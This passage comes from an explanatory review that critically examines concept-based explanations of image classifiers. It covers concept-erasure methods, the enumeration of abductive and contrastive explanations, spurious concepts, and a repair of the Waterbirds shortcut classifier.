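This is a projection, which removes the part of z that lies along one direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. In practice, concept directions overlap, so erasing one concept can also weaken another. Suppose the space has two dimensions, the direction for water is (1, 0), the direction for boat is (0.6, 0.8), and the image vector is (2, 1). Its product with each direction is 2. Subtracting the water part leaves (0, 1), which reduces the product with the boat direction from 2 to 0.8.

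The method that Canizales and colleagues propose, called Ortho, looks for the nearest vector that has a product of 0 with the erased concepts and the same products as before with all the others. Here that is (0, 2.5). The general formula is

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

where the columns of C are the concept directions, t lists the desired products, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which exists even if some directions are redundant. The more two directions overlap, the further the vector has to move to lose one concept and keep the other. The head may then receive a vector unlike any that a real photograph produces.

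The paper compares Ortho with two existing methods, SPLiCE and LEACE. SPLiCE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few concept directions and sets the erased concept's weight to 0. This rewriting loses anything the vocabulary can't express, even when no concept is erased. LEACE uses images with and without the concept to compute the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

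The maps between the two spaces weaken all three methods. In one check, a separately trained detector measured horns in the classifier's own space. For the image network ResNet18, the horn score was 0.77 originally, 0.65 after mapping to CLIP's space and back, and 0.42 when horns were erased in CLIP's space before mapping back. For VGG19, another image network, mapping alone lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.44, and erasing horns lowered it to 0.28. Canizales and colleagues count this check as passed because the score fell, but a decision that survives such an erasure may still rely on the remaining information about horns.

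### The assumption that makes the search possible

A set of concepts is an abductive explanation only if the decision stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts and ten in the set, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original decision, so erasing all the other concepts together and running the head once is enough.

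The assumption fails when a photograph contains evidence against its class. Suppose water adds 2 points to "duck", a flat beak adds 2, a tree subtracts 3, and the head outputs "duck" if the total is above 0. With all three concepts the total is 1, so the output is "duck". Water alone gives 2 and passes the single check. But water and the tree together give −1, so water isn't sufficient.

To see how often this matters, the researchers took the most common abductive explanations and restored up to ten random concepts, one after another. The decision stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier and the class. They consider this adequate support in a probabilistic sense, which seems generous for the lowest figure, where the decision changed in nearly half of the cases.

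For contrastive explanations, they prove that the single check gives the same minimal sets with or without the assumption. Their faster algorithm still needs the assumption because it shrinks a set by removing one concept at a time. Without the assumption, a set might stop working when it loses any one concept but work again when it loses two.

### Listing the explanations

Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set whole, and the classifier's answer would have to both change and stay the same. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, that is, the minimal sets containing at least one concept from each, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022)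 points out that a feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.

The algorithm XpEnum uses this to find both kinds together. It proposes a smallest set that hits all the contrastive explanations found so far and doesn't contain an abductive explanation it already has. If keeping only this set preserves the decision, the algorithm shrinks it to an abductive explanation. Otherwise everything outside the set is enough to change the decision, and the algorithm shrinks that to a contrastive one. On the duck photograph it could run like this:

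| Round | Concepts kept | Decision | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | finch | contrastive: {water, reeds} |
| 2 | water | duck | abductive: {water} |
| 3 | reeds | finch | contrastive: {water, beak} |
| 4 | beak, reeds | duck | abductive: {beak, reeds} |

No candidate remains after the fourth round, so the list is complete. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

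Two other algorithms complement XpEnum. NaiveEnum tries all single concepts and then all pairs, skipping any pair that contains an explanation it has already found. XpSatEnum searches for explanations that many images share. It collects the explanations found for all images in a group, tests each one on every other image and shrinks it where possible.

### Thousands of explanations for one decision

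Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers: CLIP itself, and ResNet18 and VGG19 each trained on two datasets. RIVAL10 has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT has satellite images of ten kinds of land. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 words, selected from common words in image captions. The researchers grouped images by behaviour, such as "cars classified correctly" or "lakes mistaken for pasture". The table shows the average number of explanations per image with Ortho:

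| Classifier and behaviour | Abductive, XpEnum | Abductive, XpSatEnum | Contrastive, XpEnum | Contrastive, XpSatEnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, annual crops | 7 | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| VGG19, deer mistaken for cars | 17 | 25 | 7 | 13 |
| ResNet18, cars | 43 | 548 | 8 | 1,602 |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | 195 | 10,234 | 52 | 665 |

Even these numbers are incomplete, because the researchers stopped XpEnum after 250 rounds. It found an average of 247 explanations per lake image, so it must have reached that limit on most lake images.

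Redundant evidence alone can produce such numbers. If a decision follows the rule "at least 5 of these 10 concepts", each of the rule's 252 five-concept conjunctions is an abductive explanation, and there are 210 contrastive explanations with six concepts each. The vocabularies contain many near-synonyms, which makes such redundancy more likely. For the lakes, erasing any one of "sea", "ocean", "fog" and "mist" changed the decision on at least 98% of the images.

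A decision can therefore have more than one correct rule. For the same photograph, the example-level rules "water, therefore duck" and "flat beak and reeds, therefore duck" can both be correct, so a concept's absence from the rule a user sees is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. The complete list of abductive explanations supports stronger conclusions. If a concept appears in every explanation, erasing it alone changes the decision, and if it appears in none, the decision never depends on it. Both conclusions hold only for the given vocabulary and erasure method, and only if the monotonicity assumption (that restoring concepts is harmless) is true for the image.

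A person doesn't have to read all the explanations, though. For each of the four behaviours the researchers discuss in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method, meaning that at least one of those explanations applied to each image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. These figures leave out images whose class stayed the same even when the researchers erased the whole vocabulary. With CLIP and 150 words, these could make up as much as a quarter of all images.

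To test whether explanations generalise, the researchers split the images of a behaviour into two halves and compared the most common explanations in each. They measured overlap as the number of shared explanations divided by the number of distinct ones. For example, if four of the top five explanations are the same in both halves, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The most common explanations were stable in most cases. This shows that they aren't accidents of a few photographs, but not that the classifier depends on the concepts in them, because if ducks are always on water, water can appear in the explanations for both halves even if the classifier ignores it.

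### Words that have nothing to do with the picture

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, sorted the vocabulary into words relevant and irrelevant to a class. Most explanations contained relevant words, but many mixed them with irrelevant ones. One of the five most common explanations for ships in CLIP was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. For VGG19 and satellite images of annual crops, keeping only "modest" preserved the decision on 96% of images, "memorial" on 90% and "ghost" on 86%.

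Canizales and colleagues present irrelevant concepts in the rules as a way to detect spurious reasoning. This is convincing for water behind ships, but not for modesty in a field, because modesty isn't visible. The map from VGG19's 4,096 numbers to CLIP's 512 may be mixing directions together, and the researchers also suspect that the maps are at fault. Erasing a direction can show that the classifier's decision depends on it, but not that the direction is labeled with the right word.

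The choice of erasure method matters even more. For frogs that CLIP classified correctly, the most common explanations were:

| Method | Most common abductive explanation | Images | Most common contrastive explanation | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | reptile(+) | 94% | reptile(+), insect(+), snail(+), pigeon(−), beef(−), wheat(−) | 10% |
| SPLiCE | reptile(+), marsh(+), snail(+), cricket(+), aquarium(+) | 2% | reptile(+) | 99% |
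| LEACE | none found | | insect(+), monarch(−) | 78% |

Keeping only "reptile" is nearly always enough to preserve the decision with Ortho, but rarely with SPLiCE. Erasing only "reptile" nearly always changes the decision with SPLiCE, while Ortho usually requires erasing other concepts too. A user who asked whether the classifier needs the concept would therefore get opposite answers from the two methods. One likely reason is that Ortho preserves the strengths of all the other words, so related words such as "snail" can still support the decision, whereas SPLiCE starts from a description with only a few words, so little else can support it. All three methods give "reptile" an important role, but a rule based on one of them should name the method.

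### Removing the concept from the picture

The researchers also used an image-editing model to remove the concepts in contrastive explanations from the photographs. For example, they erased the sea and freight around ships and filled the space with white, dirt or grass. If the explanations were about visible things, these edits should have changed the classifiers' predictions, but 96% of the edited images kept their original class. The removed concepts were still present in the edited images' vectors, so the researchers concluded that the encoders infer such concepts from context.

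A ship may be enough to make an encoder represent the sea. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models, which may infer a patient's race from other details, such as a name, after someone deletes it from a medical question. Stating a different race is more reliable than deleting it, but replacing the sea with grass evidently wasn't enough here. The explanation {sea, freight} therefore means that the head depends on certain directions in the vector, not that the classifier would fail to recognise a ship on dry land.

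Claims about what would happen if the scene itself were different also require knowing how concepts influence one another in the world. For example, draining a lake would remove the reeds and probably the ducks too. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) therefore adds a causal graph of these influences. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the concepts in their rules may not reflect a causal effect, and leave the interactions between concepts to future work.

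### Correcting concept values

Ghosh and colleagues also intervened on the experts they had trained to imitate a vision transformer on CUB, by setting each expert's most important concepts to their true values. Correcting 20 concepts raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. They report this for the harder photographs, which only the last two experts cover. But 91% is also the accuracy of all the experts together, so it isn't clear which photographs the two figures describe.

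The experts clearly respond to their concepts, and a birdwatcher who corrected the concept values could improve the predictions. But the "true" values on CUB are voted labels, so 20 of them may reveal much of the answer. A birdwatcher who could report only what the photograph shows would probably improve the predictions less.

As in the zeroing test, the original transformer never received the changed values.

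### Repairing the Waterbirds classifier

The water birds and land birds provide a stronger test because Ghosh and colleagues built the shortcut themselves. They put most water birds in front of oceans and lakes and most land birds in front of forests and bamboo, then trained a network to separate the two groups. It correctly classified 96% of water birds shown on water, but only 67% of those shown on land. When the experts imitated this network, their rule for one misclassified water bird included "forest".

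The researchers then treated the background as a nuisance variable. They inserted layers that estimate the part of each feature that the background labels can predict and subtract it, and continued training the network. They then trained new experts to imitate the repaired network. These experts correctly classified about 89% to 91% of water birds, whether on water or on land.

The original classifier scored 96% on one kind of photograph and 67% on the other, so the 29-point gap is direct evidence about that classifier. The rule added a name for the problem, which would be valuable if nobody knew where to look, but the researchers already knew. The repair also needed background labels that few real datasets have. The figures of 89% to 91% are for the experts, so the comparison changes both the network's training and the kind of model that makes the prediction. The small gap after the repair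 is encouraging, but the proper comparison would use the repaired network's subgroup accuracies.

The same distinction applies to the other tests:

| Test | What changes | Model that makes the measured predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing concepts from the vector | activations | original classifier, from that layer onwards |
| Removing concepts with an image editor | pixels | original classifier |
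| Water birds on water and on land, before the repair | background | original classifier |
| Water birds on water and on land, after the repair | background | experts imitating the repaired classifier |
| Setting 20 concepts to their true values | input of the experts | experts |
| Setting the ten most important concepts to zero | input of the experts | experts |

A faithful copy can depend on different concepts from the original. Suppose the duck classifier relies on water, but the expert that imitates it doesn't have "water" on its list of concepts. The expert learns to use the flat beak instead and agrees with the classifier on all 1,000 photographs. Setting "flat beak" to zero then makes the expert label every duck "finch", while the classifier would still recognise a swimming duck with its beak painted over. A photograph of a duck on land would reveal the difference, because the expert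 would label it "duck" and the classifier would label it "finch".
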